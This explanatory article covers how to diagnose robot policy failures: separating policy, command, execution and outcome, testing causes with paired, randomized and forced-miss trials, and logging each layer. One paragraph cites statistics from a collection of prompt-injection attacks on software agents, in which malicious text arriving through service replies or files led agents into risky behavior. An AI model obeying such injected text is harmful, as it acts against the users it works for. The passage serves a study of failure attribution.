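# Finding out why a robot policy failed: separating policy, execution and outcome, and testing causes with paired and randomized trials

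## Why a failed run does not show what went wrong

Robot failure diagnosis means finding out why a robot did not complete its task. It is especially hard with robots that handle objects, because one attempt to lift a cup or open a door depends on cameras, software, motors and the contact between fingers and object, and a fault in any of them can end the attempt in much the same way. Laboratories usually report a success rate, the share of attempts that end with the task complete, and many also keep a video of each run. Neither record shows which part failed. Most of the research on better methods dates from 2025 and 2026, much of it has appeared only as preprints, and a large part of the evidence comes from simulated robots.

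### The control loop

A robot that handles objects works in a repeating cycle called the control loop. Cameras and joint sensors supply an observation, which consists of images of the scene and the positions of the arm and gripper. The policy is the rule for choosing the next command from what the robot has observed. A command is a target for motion or for the gripper, such as "hand two centimeters to the left, fingers closed". A low-level controller, which is a fast and fairly simple program, drives the motors toward that target. Execution is the motion the robot actually makes, which can differ from the command because a motor is weak, a joint sticks or something is in the way. The motion changes the world (a cube rises, slides or falls), the cameras record the changed scene, and the cycle repeats. The outcome is the resulting state of the world, including whether the task is complete.

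Command and execution are easy to confuse because they nearly coincide on a robot that is working properly, but they may differ on another robot body. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys what engineers must redo when they move a model from one robot to another. It points out that the same commanded hand displacement may produce different physical behavior on two robots. For example, a different gripper changes how the robot makes contact with an object.

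Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. They often issue an action chunk, a short series of commands sent at once, before the next observation arrives. The VLA policy in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), takes in three camera views, sixteen numbers that describe the robot's state, and an instruction. It produces chunks of 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds at the 20 frames per second of its training recordings. If a robot carries out a whole chunk before the policy receives another observation and a cube slips out of its hand early on, the remaining commands stay the same, so the empty hand still moves to the destination and opens.

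### One dropped cube, four explanations

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a cube in a bowl. The arm picks up the cube and swings toward the bowl, but the cube falls to the table on the way. A camera on the far side of the table records the run. At least four explanations fit the recording.

When the cube lands beside the bowl, the policy may have misinterpreted the instruction and aimed for that spot. The fix is then clearer wording, or training examples in which "in the bowl" and "beside the bowl" lead to different motions. Alternatively, the policy may have been aiming for the bowl but commanded the gripper to open a second too soon. Better examples of when to let go might fix that, but rewording the instruction would not. The policy may also have correctly commanded the fingers to stay closed while a worn motor let them ease apart. The gripper then needs repair, and retraining the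 policy would not help. Or the fingers may have stayed where the command put them and the cube slipped out, which calls for rubber pads, a slower swing or a firmer grip.

Causes can also combine. Domae and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the right motion for an object, but the gripper slips while carrying it out. They classify the primary failure as one of execution, but allow that there may be a secondary cause earlier in the system, which did not account for how the new hand makes contact. They argue that engineers cannot tell from a failure rate alone whether to improve the model or revise its connection to the robot.

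In simulation, the policy built by Wang and colleagues completed 80% of tasks that required a single skill. When a planning program chained such skills into tasks of 2 to 15 steps, with the robot driving between workspaces, success fell to 19%. Some of that fall was inevitable, because even if every step succeeded independently 80% of the time, the average success rate over those tasks would be 41%. The remaining gap suggests that chaining causes additional failures, but the success rates do not show whether those failures come from the plan, where the robot stops or the grasp.

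Watching the video more closely may not reveal when a failure began. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the gripper opens too early, at 13.7 seconds, while the scene still looks normal. The spill becomes visible only at 16.4 seconds. The method finds the earlier moment from the robot's own readings of its gripper and hand position. Those readings show that the fingers opened, but on their own they don't show whether a command opened them.

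It is also far easier to detect that a run failed than to identify how it failed. On runs averaging 12 seconds, the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.8% at detecting failure from video and 49.5% at identifying its type. When also given the robot's raw readings, it identified 60.3% of the types correctly. ProTracer, which first turns those readings into short written descriptions, identified 72.9%.

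Some causes of failure are not recorded by any of a robot's sensors. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated two robot arms at a locked door. One arm has to turn a spring-loaded key and hold it while the other pushes. The door opens only if the push exceeds a hidden threshold while the key is turned. In 133 failed attempts, the only fault was that the hands acted at different times. In another 119, the push was also too weak. When the key hand was late, the pushing hand applied the same force on every such attempt at a given door, so the two kinds of failure differed only in how much force the lock required, which the robot could not sense. Bonin and colleagues calculated that the best possible method of telling the two kinds apart from those recordings would score 0.500, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

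Sensor readings can also mislead. A late key produces the same readings on the pushing hand as a lock that needs more force. A repair based on those readings would make the robot push harder, which would not help if the key was late.

### What a label adds

The usual next step is for a person or an AI model to label each failed run from a fixed list. *RoboFAC* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses six labels: step omission, wrong object, position deviation, orientation deviation, grasping error and timing error. It defines a grasping error as the gripper closing less than it should, so that the robot misses the object or lets it slip. This label would fit the dropped cube whether the policy commanded too loose a grip or the command was correct and the gripper didn't close as far as commanded.

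Reviewers can agree on a failure's label even when the label doesn't name the cause, as in the annotation study in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*. Wang and colleagues assigned each of the 81 failures in 100 simulated runs to task planning, to navigation and base positioning (where the robot parks itself before it reaches), or to manipulation. They based each label on the earliest error that blocked completion and that the robot never recovered from, so if a missed grasp led to a failed placement, they labeled the missed grasp. To check the labels, three reviewers independently judged a random 30 of the failures. They were unanimous on 26, including 13 of the 15 manipulation failures. Besides video, they had the planner's history, the robot's states and the simulator's record of the objects.

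This high agreement shows that trained people can apply the rule consistently. The reviewers agreed on the stage at which a run first went wrong beyond recovery. All three could label a premature command to open the gripper, a gripper that lost its hold and a cube that slid out as "manipulation", even though the repairs would differ. Narrower labels do not necessarily help. Reviewers sorted a further sample of 30 failures into eleven narrower types and were unanimous on 24. One type, "object dropped during transport", describes the cube's case exactly but does not explain why the cube was dropped.

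A failure label may also miss the original cause. When Wang and colleagues added a correction to where the robot stands before it reaches for something, 15 runs that had failed now succeeded, including four labeled "manipulation". The arm's trouble in those four may have begun with a badly placed base. Chance may also have played a part, since four other runs went from success to failure under the same change, and the researchers warn against reading the counts as a one-to-one causal breakdown.

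Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label assigned by reading a finished record cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that occurs alongside it. They write about software agents built on language models, but the same logic applies to robots. Suppose the arm was moving fast in nine out of ten runs that ended with a dropped cube. That is not evidence that speed caused the drops if the arm was also moving fast in nine out of ten successful runs. Even if fast movement were more common in the failed runs, it might not be the cause. A distant bowl might lead to both a faster swing and a longer carry, and the longer carry might be what causes the drop.

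Their own example comes from a collection of attacks on software agents, in which malicious text reaches the agent either through a service's reply or through a local source such as a file. Of the 9,199 attacks that succeeded, 84.9% came through a service's reply, but so did 84.6% of all the test cases, so the first figure does not show that this route is more dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and of risky behavior, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not tell whether the route made any difference.

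Labels from AI models may also be inaccurate. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026), a study of how robot policies respond to reworded instructions, also examined whether a policy's generated videos of its own future could help explain its errors. Two vision-language models labeled the videos in place of human annotators. The labels brought no measurable benefit and were too unreliable to support a conclusion about the videos.

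Labels are still useful. They take no robot time, can cover thousands of runs, and suggest what to test first. Wang and colleagues used labels to choose their changes, which together raised success from 18% to 49% on simulated runs not used in development. Ye and colleagues trained a model on labeled failures and let it advise a real robot during four tasks, with a relative improvement of 29.1%. The advice evidently helped, but a robot told to grip again more firmly may succeed whatever fault loosened the first grip, so the improvement doesn't show that the labels were correct. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also accept the use of labels, provided that someone has validated the labeling method against cases in which an experiment established the cause.

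### Changing one thing and running again

Such an experiment begins with an intervention, a change to one named part of the system or scene. For example, *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) recorded the inputs that a VLA policy received each time it planned new motions during one successful run. It then gave the policy the same inputs with a noun in the instruction replaced, and started the policy's calculation from the same random noise. Any difference in the resulting commands therefore comes from the wording. The robot never carried out the altered commands, so the test covers only the policy's choices, not their execution or outcome.

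A comparison run, done without the intervention, shows what would have happened anyway. Suppose an engineer responds to the dropped cube by gluing rubber pads to the fingers, and on the next try the cube reaches the bowl. The pads may have caused the success, but the robot might also have succeeded on a second try with bare fingers. Only further runs with bare fingers can show how often that happens.

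Pairing means giving two runs the same starting conditions so that they differ only in the intervention. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, a policy starts twice from the same scene. The instruction mentions the target first in one run and the reference object first in the other. Bonin and colleagues could match runs more closely because every attempt at their simulated lock replays exactly. For the 119 attempts that were both mistimed and too weak, correcting the timing alone opened the door in 3, lowering the lock's threshold alone opened it in none, and doing both opened it in all 119. Where timing was the only fault, correcting it fixed 127 of 133 attempts. Physical robots cannot replay a run exactly, and software may not either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restored copies of a saved state can diverge from the run they came from.

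Random assignment uses chance to decide which trials receive the intervention. If an engineer tests bare fingers all morning and padded fingers all afternoon, the gripper's motor is warm and the light has changed by the afternoon, and either might affect how often the cube falls. If the engineer tosses a coin before each trial instead, a warm motor is as likely to coincide with bare fingers as with padded ones. The same is true of influences that nobody thought to measure.

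## Telling apart two policies that act over many steps

In some explanations of the dropped cube, the policy chose the wrong command. To test such an explanation, an investigator has to work out which of two rules the robot is following. One rule might open the gripper after a fixed time, and the other when the bowl comes into view. If the bowl always stands in the same place, both rules produce the same commands and the same success rate. Their commands differ only when somebody moves the bowl or the arm arrives late.

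### Policies and runs in symbols

Write o₁ for the first observation in a run, c₁ for the first command, and so on. The history at step t is everything the policy has observed and commanded up to that point:

hₜ = (o₁, c₁, o₂, c₂, …, cₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A sequential policy π assigns a probability π(c | h) to every possible command c after every possible history h. After each history, a policy without randomness gives one command a probability of 1 and all others 0. The instruction counts as part of the first observation. A policy that uses only the latest camera image also fits the definition, because it assigns the same probabilities after all histories that end in the same image.

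The world supplies the next observation, with probability P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, cₜ). This term covers everything that happens between a command and the next image, so it includes both the body's execution and the effect on the objects. The probability of a whole run is the product of all these terms:

P(run) = P(o₁) × π(c₁ | h₁) × P(o₂ | h₁, c₁) × π(c₂ | h₂) × P(o₃ | h₂, c₂) × …

Now suppose that the robot is following either policy A or policy B. To weigh the evidence in a run, the investigator divides its probability under A by its probability under B. The world terms are the same in both products, so they cancel:

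P(run under A) / P(run under B) = [π_A(c₁ | h₁) / π_B(c₁ | h₁)] × [π_A(c₂ | h₂) / π_B(c₂ | h₂)] × …

This ratio includes only the histories that occurred in the run. If A and B would have acted the same way after each of them, the ratio is 1, and the run gives no reason to prefer either policy.

### What runs leave open

More runs do not remove this limit. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove a theorem about policies that choose an action from the current state. The result carries over to policies with memory if the whole history counts as the state. Let μ(s) be how often a policy visits state s, with later steps counting for less, and let ρ(s, a) be how often it takes action a there. Then

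ρ(s, a) = μ(s) × π(a | s)

If two policies have the same ρ, they visit the same states and choose actions with the same probabilities in each of them, because summing ρ over all actions gives μ, and dividing ρ by μ gives the policy. The division works only where μ is above zero. In a state that neither policy visits, ρ is zero whatever the policies would do there, so even unlimited data cannot determine how they would act in that state.

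A policy's behavior in unvisited states can matter a great deal. Bergerault and colleagues describe a game with several players in which a copied policy matches the expert exactly in every visited state. A player who departs from the expected strategy can still gain an advantage that grows in proportion to the effective length of the game, because the departure leads to states that the demonstrations never covered. A slipping cube can likewise put a robot in a state outside its demonstrations.

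They also show that matching how often each state occurs is not enough if the actions differ. In one small game, two policies spend a third of their time in each of three states, but one earns an average reward of 2/3 per step and the other loses 1. This is one reason to record a robot's commands as well as its motion.

A real robot's camera images never repeat exactly, so the investigator must also decide which differences between histories to ignore. For a grasp, the difference that matters might be whether the fingers are holding anything.

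### A forced miss

Two policies for picking up a cube might both move the hand over the cube at step one, lower the hand at step two and close the fingers at step three. At step four, policy A always lifts the hand. Policy B lifts it only if the finger sensors show that the fingers have closed on something. Otherwise, it opens the fingers and tries again.

Policies A and B issue the same commands unless a grasp misses, in which case only B tries once more. Suppose that 2% of grasps miss. About 36% of 50-run tests (0.98⁵⁰) would then contain no miss, and so nothing that could separate the two policies. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, the investigator needs 149 runs. Even the expected success rates are close. If B's second try also misses 2% of the time, A succeeds in 98% of runs and B in 99.96%, a difference of about one success in 50 runs.

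The investigator can instead cause a miss by pulling the cube aside just before the fingers close. Policy A then lifts an empty hand and policy B opens its fingers, so one trial can tell them apart. A partly random policy may need a few more trials. If A always lifts after a miss and B does so one time in ten, a single empty lift is ten times as likely under A as under B, and two empty lifts in independent trials are a hundred times as likely.

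The forced miss does not show how B detects an empty hand. A policy C that lifts only if a camera shows the cube between the fingers would respond the same way. To tell B from C, the investigator could let the grasp succeed and cover the camera once the fingers close, so B lifts and C does not. The forced miss should also resemble the misses that happen in use. A cube that somebody pulls away lies flat and clear of the hand, but a cube that the fingers knock may lean against one of them.

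### What ordinary runs can show

Some policies differ so much in their ordinary runs that an investigator who records more than success can tell them apart without intervening. In *RoboEval*, Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) tested policies on eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In a box-packing task, π0.5, a VLA policy with broad prior training, succeeded in 54% of runs, and ACT, a smaller policy trained only for that task, succeeded in 48%. Each figure has a margin of 14 percentage points, so the success rates do not separate the two policies, but their motion does. The hands traveled an average of 4.6 meters under π0.5 and 1.7 meters under ACT, and their jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) was four times as high under π0.5. Running time does not explain so large a difference in distance, because runs averaged 3.7 seconds under π0.5 and 3.4 under ACT.

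Both policies drove the same simulated robot in the same kinds of scenes, so the world terms were the same and the difference in motion must come from the commands. With two physical robots, it could also come from a worn motor. The measurements do not show what either policy responds to, and smooth motion does not prove skill. ACT moved with less jerk than the human demonstrators in all eight tasks, which Wang, Ung and colleagues attribute to smoothing in learned motion and to the small corrections people make when steering a robot by hand.

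Measuring progress can also distinguish between policies that never succeed. In a tray-lifting task, three policies failed every trial but completed between about 35% and 48% of the task's stages on average. These figures help an investigator choose which stage to intervene in.

At the other extreme, some policies behave identically in every ordinary run. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural networks to imitate one expert in a small simulated taxi world, where the taxi had to complete five jobs before its fuel ran out. They compared the networks using a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach and calculates the exact probabilities. They found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and completed the five jobs with probability 1.

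These networks differed internally. Gross and colleagues scored how strongly each input affected each network's output, and the 21 networks they list from the group of 82 show nine different rankings of the inputs. The second-ranked input is fuel in some networks and the taxi's position in others.

They then tested five of the networks that had behaved identically on more jobs. With six jobs, three networks still finished with probability 1, one with probability 0.875 and one with probability 0.5. With seven jobs, the probabilities ranged from 0 to 1. Five-job runs could not have revealed these differences, because no taxi in them has a sixth job to do after finishing five. The rankings showed that the networks differed internally, but Gross and colleagues leave open whether a ranking predicts how a network will fail. This toy problem serves here mainly to prove that networks that behave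 identically on one task can behave differently on a slightly longer one.

### Changing the instruction

A robot may do the right thing because it followed the instruction or because it learned to always do that thing in that scene. An investigator can test which by keeping the scene and changing the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language* with LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 simulated tasks. They took scenes from LIBERO, a standard set of robot tasks on which the policies had trained, and instructed the robot to do something else that was possible in the same layout.

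Across the set, π0.5 completed the task in the new instruction in 13.2% of runs and the old training task in 60.9%. Since the robot often carried out the old task competently instead, it was responding too little to the words. The 13.2% success rate alone could also have meant that it lacked the skill for the new task. Fang and colleagues also found that the gripper touched the object in the instruction in 30.8% of runs. In more than half of those runs, the robot seems to have found the right object and then failed to handle it properly.

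Tests without the instruction confirmed that the scene influences what the policy does. On the original LIBERO tasks, π0.5 still succeeded in 51.7% of these runs, compared with 96.9% when it had the instruction. Success without the instruction fell to 10.2% on a group of tasks that all share one scene, because the picture alone could not indicate which task to do.

A test can also reword the instruction while keeping the task the same. *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) did this for 120 simulated tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 38.0% of runs when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination. It succeeded in 33.5% when the instruction described only the desired result, as in "The banana should be in the bowl", and in 22.8% when it expressed a broader wish, such as having the objects sorted by color. Wishes that named no action, object or destination still led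 to success in 18.8% of runs, about half the rate for full instructions. In many of these scenes, the task may be apparent without the instruction, as in LIBERO-CF.

A policy may also have every skill a long task needs but fail to use them in sequence. Xu and Wu tested this on 56 multi-part tasks with complete instructions, giving the policy either all the commands at the start or one at a time. Giving one command at a time raised success for all three policies they tested, and π0-FAST's success rate rose from 8.2% to 19.5%. The wording was the same in both conditions, so missing information about the task cannot explain the difference.

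The gain may come from shorter commands or from having the simulator keep track of progress. In the one-at-a-time condition, the simulator issued the next command when a part was complete or its time ran out. A policy given the whole list had to judge its own progress from the images. An investigator could separate the two explanations by issuing single commands at fixed times, without the simulator's check.

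### Changing the observation

Removing an object from view is a simple change of observation. For one group of tasks, Fang and colleagues kept the new instructions but removed the object that the robot had learned to pick up in that scene. Average success over three policies rose from 20% to 40%. The object had evidently been distracting the robot from its instructions, although removing it may also have made the tasks physically easier.

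Changing a sensor reading allows a finer test, but it matters whether the test is open loop or closed loop. In an open-loop test, the investigator feeds the policy recorded observations, alters one of them and compares the policy's commands with and without the change. The commands don't affect what the policy observes next. *Encoded but Not in Control* used this kind of test, replacing a noun in the instruction during a replay. In a closed-loop test, the robot carries out the altered commands and the policy receives the resulting observations.

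Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, ran both kinds of test on simulated policies that receive an object's position as numbers. During training, Malili added random errors to the position, with a standard deviation of 6, 12 or 24 mm, so that the policies would rely less on it. In the open-loop test, Malili shifted the reported position by 5 mm either way at moments from recorded demonstrations and measured how much the commanded motion changed. α is the strength of this response relative to that of a policy trained without noise.

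One group was diffusion policies, which produce a chunk of commands by starting from random numbers and refining them in stages. On a task of picking up a can, the diffusion policies trained with 24 mm of noise had an α of 0.087, meaning that an error in the reading had less than a tenth of its usual effect on their commands. By this test, they look very robust.

Their robustness comes from a clue in the demonstrations. A person who steers the robot moves the hand toward the can, so the position of the hand already indicates roughly where the can is. The policy combines that clue with the reading according to

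α = V / (V + s²)

where V is the variance of the clue's error and s is the size of the noise in the reading. For diffusion policies on the can task, the clue's error is about 7 mm. With 12 mm of noise, α is 49 / (49 + 144), or about 0.25, and a reading that is 10 mm too far to the right shifts the estimated position of the can by only 2.5 mm.

In a closed loop, the policy itself steers the hand, so the hand's position is no longer an independent clue to where the can is. The faulty reading moves the hand slightly to the right. This new position makes the can seem further to the right, and the next faulty reading adds to the shift. Suppose, as a simplification, that each new estimate starts from the last one and moves a quarter of the remaining distance toward the reading. The 10 mm error then shifts the estimate by 2.5 mm in total after the first look, 4.4 mm after the second and 9.0 mm after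 the eighth.

Malili's closed-loop test applied a constant 10 mm error throughout each run and measured where the hand was when the fingers first closed. For all 15 policies that met the criteria set in advance, the error had a larger effect than in the open-loop test. Eight followed the faulty reading fully and seven followed it partly.

The policies that looked most robust in open loop also failed most often. With perfect readings, diffusion policies trained with 0, 6, 12 and 24 mm of noise completed the can task in 100%, 88%, 65% and 22% of runs. Malili noticed this pattern after seeing the data, then wrote down predictions for new policies before testing them. The predicted success rates were 76.0% and 40.2%, and the measured rates were 75.8% and 37.5%. But the pattern was weak for a simpler type of network, and the amount of training noise predicted success as well as α did. The tests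 therefore don't show that a low α causes the failures.

An open-loop test can isolate the effect of one observation on one command because the rest of the history stays fixed. It cannot show how that effect builds up over a run. A closed-loop test can, but the two runs have different histories after the first altered command, so later differences cannot be attributed to a single decision.

Closed-loop runs alone also can't always reveal a faulty position reading. If the reading places the can 10 mm too far to the right, then until the hand touches the can, the policy receives exactly the observations it would receive if the can really stood there. A hand that closes in the wrong place is therefore not evidence of a bad policy. To find the fault, the investigator needs a separate measurement of where the can was.

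### Changing the history

To test whether a policy uses past observations, the investigator keeps the latest observation fixed and changes the earlier ones. For example, the latest image might show closed fingers that hide whatever is between them, while the earlier images show a good grasp in one trial and a miss in the other. If the policy's commands differ between the trials, it is using the past. If they are the same, this difference in the past had no effect at that moment, though another one might.

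A spliced history may contain a jump that never happens in a real run, and the policy may respond to that jump. Reaching the same moment by two real routes is safer, but it requires a way to restore the robot and the objects to a chosen point partway through a run.

Such a test is worth running because a policy's own past actions can influence what it does next. Malili cites earlier work in which policies trained by imitation relied on their past actions when the history revealed them. A policy like that might keep lifting mainly because it was already lifting. The amount of history also affects how a policy uses its sensors. In a simulated nut-assembly task with 12 mm of noise, diffusion policies that saw one, two or four image frames' worth of readings had α values of 0.19, 0.31 and 0.49, respectively. A longer history lets a policy average out some of the noise. However, these policies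 were trained separately, so the comparison does not show how any one of them would respond to a different past.

Even a policy without memory depends on the past if it issues actions in chunks, because the robot may be carrying out a command the policy chose from an earlier image. If "close the fingers" and "lift" belong to the same chunk, policy B cannot check its finger sensors between them, and it lifts an empty hand just as policy A would. An investigator who sees an empty lift should find out when the policy last received an observation. If the same policy opens its fingers when it receives a new observation before lifting, the chunk length caused the failure.

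### Starting from an unfamiliar state

Forcing a miss is one way to probe a policy by starting it in a state that it rarely reaches by itself. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 2,178 such starting states from failures of robot policies in simulation. In the mildest, such as a missed grasp that leaves the object where it was, the robot only has to try again. In the worst, something else in the scene has moved and now blocks the task.

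Every policy tested lost more than half of its success rate after failures. On one group of tasks, GR00T N1.5, a VLA policy, succeeded in 92% of ordinary runs but recovered from the mildest failures in 7.4% of runs, a drop that could not be predicted from its ordinary success rate. Some comparisons between policies also reversed. On another group of tasks, Wan2-Policy was 14.4 percentage points ahead of GR00T in ordinary runs but 5 points behind it after failures.

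The finer differences may be unreliable, because a vision-language model located the failures in the videos and sorted them by difficulty. The published results also give two different policies exactly the same recovery rate at all four difficulty levels on one group of tasks, which may be an error.

Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the action chunks. Recovery became steadily less common as chunks grew from 4 commands to 32, which is what we would expect from the example of policy B.

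A test of this kind shows what a policy does from a given state, but the investigator must still measure how often that state occurs. If 2% of grasps miss, a policy that never recovers from a miss fails 2 runs in 100 that way, and most of its failures may have other causes. Some of the starting points also came from other policies' failures, so the policy under test might never reach them.

The unfamiliar part of a state may be the robot's posture. After one part of a task, the arm is often in a position where no training run began. Xu and Wu tested whether this matters by returning the arm to its home position before each new command and leaving the objects in place. Compared with giving single commands without the reset, this raised success by 11.8 percentage points for π0.5 and by 5.8 points for Cosmos3-Edge, a policy that also predicts future images.

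They conclude that the policies work better from a familiar posture. That is plausible, but the reset also opened the gripper, which could free an object stuck between the fingers, and it may have stopped the arm from blocking the camera's view of the table. Trials that only open the gripper, or that move the arm out of the way without returning it to its home position, would separate these explanations.

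## Recording what was intended, commanded, done and achieved

To compare the commands of two policies, an investigator needs a log of those commands. A useful log has a separate row for each layer between the instruction and the result. All the rows need timestamps from the same clock, because a command to open the fingers could explain why a cube fell only if it came before the fall.

### One row per layer

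| Row | What to save | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The exact instruction, plus any sign of the policy's own aim, marked as inferred | What the person asked for | What the policy was aiming at |
| Command | Every target sent to the low-level controller, and the observation that preceded it | What the policy chose, and when | That the robot moved that way |
| Motion | Joint, hand and finger positions from the robot's sensors | Where the body went, if the sensors are accurate | That the fingers held anything |
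| Object | The position of each relevant object, preferably from a sensor that the policy does not use | Whether and where the object moved | What moved it |
| Verdict | Whether the goal condition held, and separately whether the robot declared the task finished | Whether the run met the stated rule | Which layer failed |

Suppose the dropped cube was 40 mm wide and the policy had commanded the fingers to close to 36 mm. The cube stops the fingers at 40 mm, and they press on it because the gripper is still driving them toward 36 mm. If the commanded opening then jumps to 80 mm and the cube falls, the policy commanded the release. If the command stays at 36 mm while the measured opening grows to 50 mm, the fingers opened without a command. If the command stays at 36 mm and the measured opening shrinks to 36 mm, the cube has slipped out from between the fingers.

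If the policy commanded the gripper to open, two of the four explanations remain possible, a mistimed release and a misread instruction. Only the goal row could distinguish between them, and that row is the hardest to fill in.

### Tracking error

Tracking error is the distance between where a command put the hand and where the hand actually went. If cₜ is the commanded position and mₜ the measured position at the same moment, then

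eₜ = ‖mₜ − cₜ‖

Suppose the commanded position, in millimeters, is (400, 0, 200) and the sensors measure (397, 0, 196). The differences are 3, 0 and 4 mm, so the tracking error is √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5 mm. That may not matter when the robot drops a cube into a bowl, but it could stop the robot from inserting a plug. Errors can be much larger; one arm stopped 6 to 7 cm short of its commanded position.

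Some tracking error comes only from delay. A hand that moves at 200 mm per second and runs 50 milliseconds behind its commands is always 10 mm behind, even if it follows the commanded path perfectly. The investigator can correct for the delay or measure the error once the hand has stopped. For the fingers, recording whether the opening is wider or narrower than commanded helps, since an opening 4 mm too wide is normal when the hand is holding a cube but suspicious when it is empty.

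A large error means the fault lies somewhere after the command, but the cause could be a weak motor, an obstacle or a target that the arm cannot reach. A small error does not rule out a faulty sensor, because a badly calibrated joint sensor may cause the controller to drive the arm to the wrong place while the log shows an error of zero.

### A measured pose and a stable grasp

*RoboDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated system that has to keep these layers separate while the robot is working. A language-model agent supervises a robot policy, which proposes commands in chunks of 32. The software calculates where the commands would take the hand, without moving the robot. The agent then either releases up to 16 of them unchanged or substitutes a correction of one to five steps. Either way, the system discards the rest of the proposal and takes a new observation.

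A log of proposed actions alone would contain many motions that never happened. RoboDoctor's records mark each action as proposed or executed and each hand pose as previewed or measured. If a second program or a person can step in, the log should also show who issued each command. Otherwise an investigator might blame the policy for a correction it didn't make.

A proposal and its preview show the motion the policy intended. A measured pose shows how close the hand came to its target, but Yu and colleagues point out that it does not show that the grasp is stable. To check the grasp, the agent needs a new camera view of the object, and even a good view may miss some condition of the task. If the hand misses its target, the agent looks for a problem with the motion. If the hand reaches the target but the object slips, the agent reconsiders how the fingers make contact.

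In one recorded run, a block slipped while the robot was building a tower. The agent changed the grasp to hold the block by its end faces, then lifted it briefly as a test before the policy placed it. A test lift like this adds evidence about the grasp to the log before the robot moves on.

RoboDoctor's software checks that the required fields are present but not that the agent's explanation is true, so a good record can still contain a wrong diagnosis. The published scores come from runs chosen afterwards, partly because they scored high, so they do not show how much the record-keeping helped.

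The object row needs a source independent of the policy wherever possible, because an error in the policy's position reading won't show up if the log copies that reading. A simulator can supply every object's position. On a physical robot, the investigator may need a second camera or markers on the objects.

### Signs of intention

A VLA policy usually doesn't output an explicit plan, so investigators use substitutes such as a written plan, the action chunk, predicted images of the future, or an object's state decoded from the network's internal activity. Each substitute needs its own test, because a plausible account of what the robot was trying to do may not reflect how the policy produced its commands.

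A written plan is the easiest record of intent to read. When RoboDoctor's agent controls the robot by itself, it keeps a list of subtasks and updates it as it observes progress. This list is good evidence of what the agent meant to do next, because the same agent issues the motions. It would be much weaker evidence about a separate policy that supplied the motions. A policy that can write out its reasoning may run with that feature off, so the log should record whether it was on.

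*STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026) shows how far a plan and a command can diverge. Its open-loop test changed only the instruction, for example from picking up a black bowl to picking up a ramekin. Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, identified the new target in all 600 cases, but the next command from OpenVLA, a VLA policy, changed noticeably in only 6.8% of them.

To decide what counts as a noticeable change, Jin and colleagues compared the seven numbers in each command, which cover the hand's translation and rotation and the gripper:

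D = √ Σᵢ ((aᵢ − a′ᵢ) / σᵢ)²

Here a and a′ are the commands before and after the change of instruction, and σᵢ is how much the i-th number usually varies. The threshold was set so that 95% of the changes caused by rewording an instruction without changing its meaning fell below it. About 5% of paraphrases therefore exceed the threshold, and OpenVLA responded to a different target only slightly more often than to different wording. When the instruction identified the target by its position relative to another object, OpenVLA responded to a different target 7.7% of the time.

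A command can also change and still aim at the wrong object, so STAGE has a separate test of direction. Let v be the commanded motion of the hand, and let θ_target and θ_other be the angles between v and the straight lines from the hand to the requested object and to a competing one. The test calculates

cos θ_target − cos θ_other

The command counts as aimed at the requested object if the result exceeds a set margin, and as aimed at the other object if the result is below minus the margin. Anything in between is ambiguous. For a motion 30 degrees away from the requested object and 60 degrees from the other, the result is cos 30° − cos 60° = 0.87 − 0.50 = 0.37, so the command counts as aimed at the requested object if the margin is below 0.37.

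On 600 instructions that described the target by its position, OpenVLA aimed 54.5% of its commands correctly, but changing the instruction had a noticeable effect only 7.7% of the time. Both can be true because an arm that always moves toward the same object is aimed correctly whenever that object is the target. Another policy, Octo, responded to 37.5% of the changes, but its commands were wrong or ambiguous about as often as OpenVLA's. An investigator who measured only correct aim or only responsiveness to instructions could mistake one for the other.

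Jin and colleagues also combined the direction test with Qwen's answers. In 51.8% of the 600 cases, Qwen found the right target and OpenVLA aimed at it. In 44.0%, Qwen found the target but OpenVLA's command was wrong or ambiguous, and in the other 4.2%, Qwen chose the wrong target. The image and instruction therefore usually contained enough information to find the object. A simple decoder could also recover the target from OpenVLA's internal activity, but that does not show that the policy uses this information to choose a command.

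The direction test uses a single command and ignores rotation, grip and obstacles, so a hand that first moves sideways around a bottle would fail it. But in 300 simulated runs, the test's labels predicted which object the hand approached over the next 20 steps, so the test is useful for the start of a reach.

### Which object the robot chose

The objects that the robot touches and moves are further evidence of its aim. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded two events in simulation. First contact is the first touch with a force of at least 0.1 newtons. Commitment is the first time the robot moves a candidate object by at least 5 cm.

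The robot's first contact with an object can be accidental. In 21 runs, it touched a wrong object first and still completed the task, and in 15 of those it moved that object less than 5 cm. Measuring commitment filters out such bumps, but the measure does not apply to tasks in which no candidate object has to move. Recording the choice also shows which failures came after it. In 50 of 315 runs, the robot touched the right object first but then failed to finish the task.

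A robot can choose the correct object without following the instruction. To test for this, Li and colleagues restarted the robot from exactly the same scene several times and asked for a different object each time. Ten policies followed every instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 starting scenes, whereas choosing at random each time would achieve 16%. The policies did worse than chance because in 68% of scenes they moved the same object whatever the instruction was, which made it impossible to follow every instruction. A language-model agent that controlled the robot through software tools followed every instruction in 44 of 50 scenes, so the tasks were possible.

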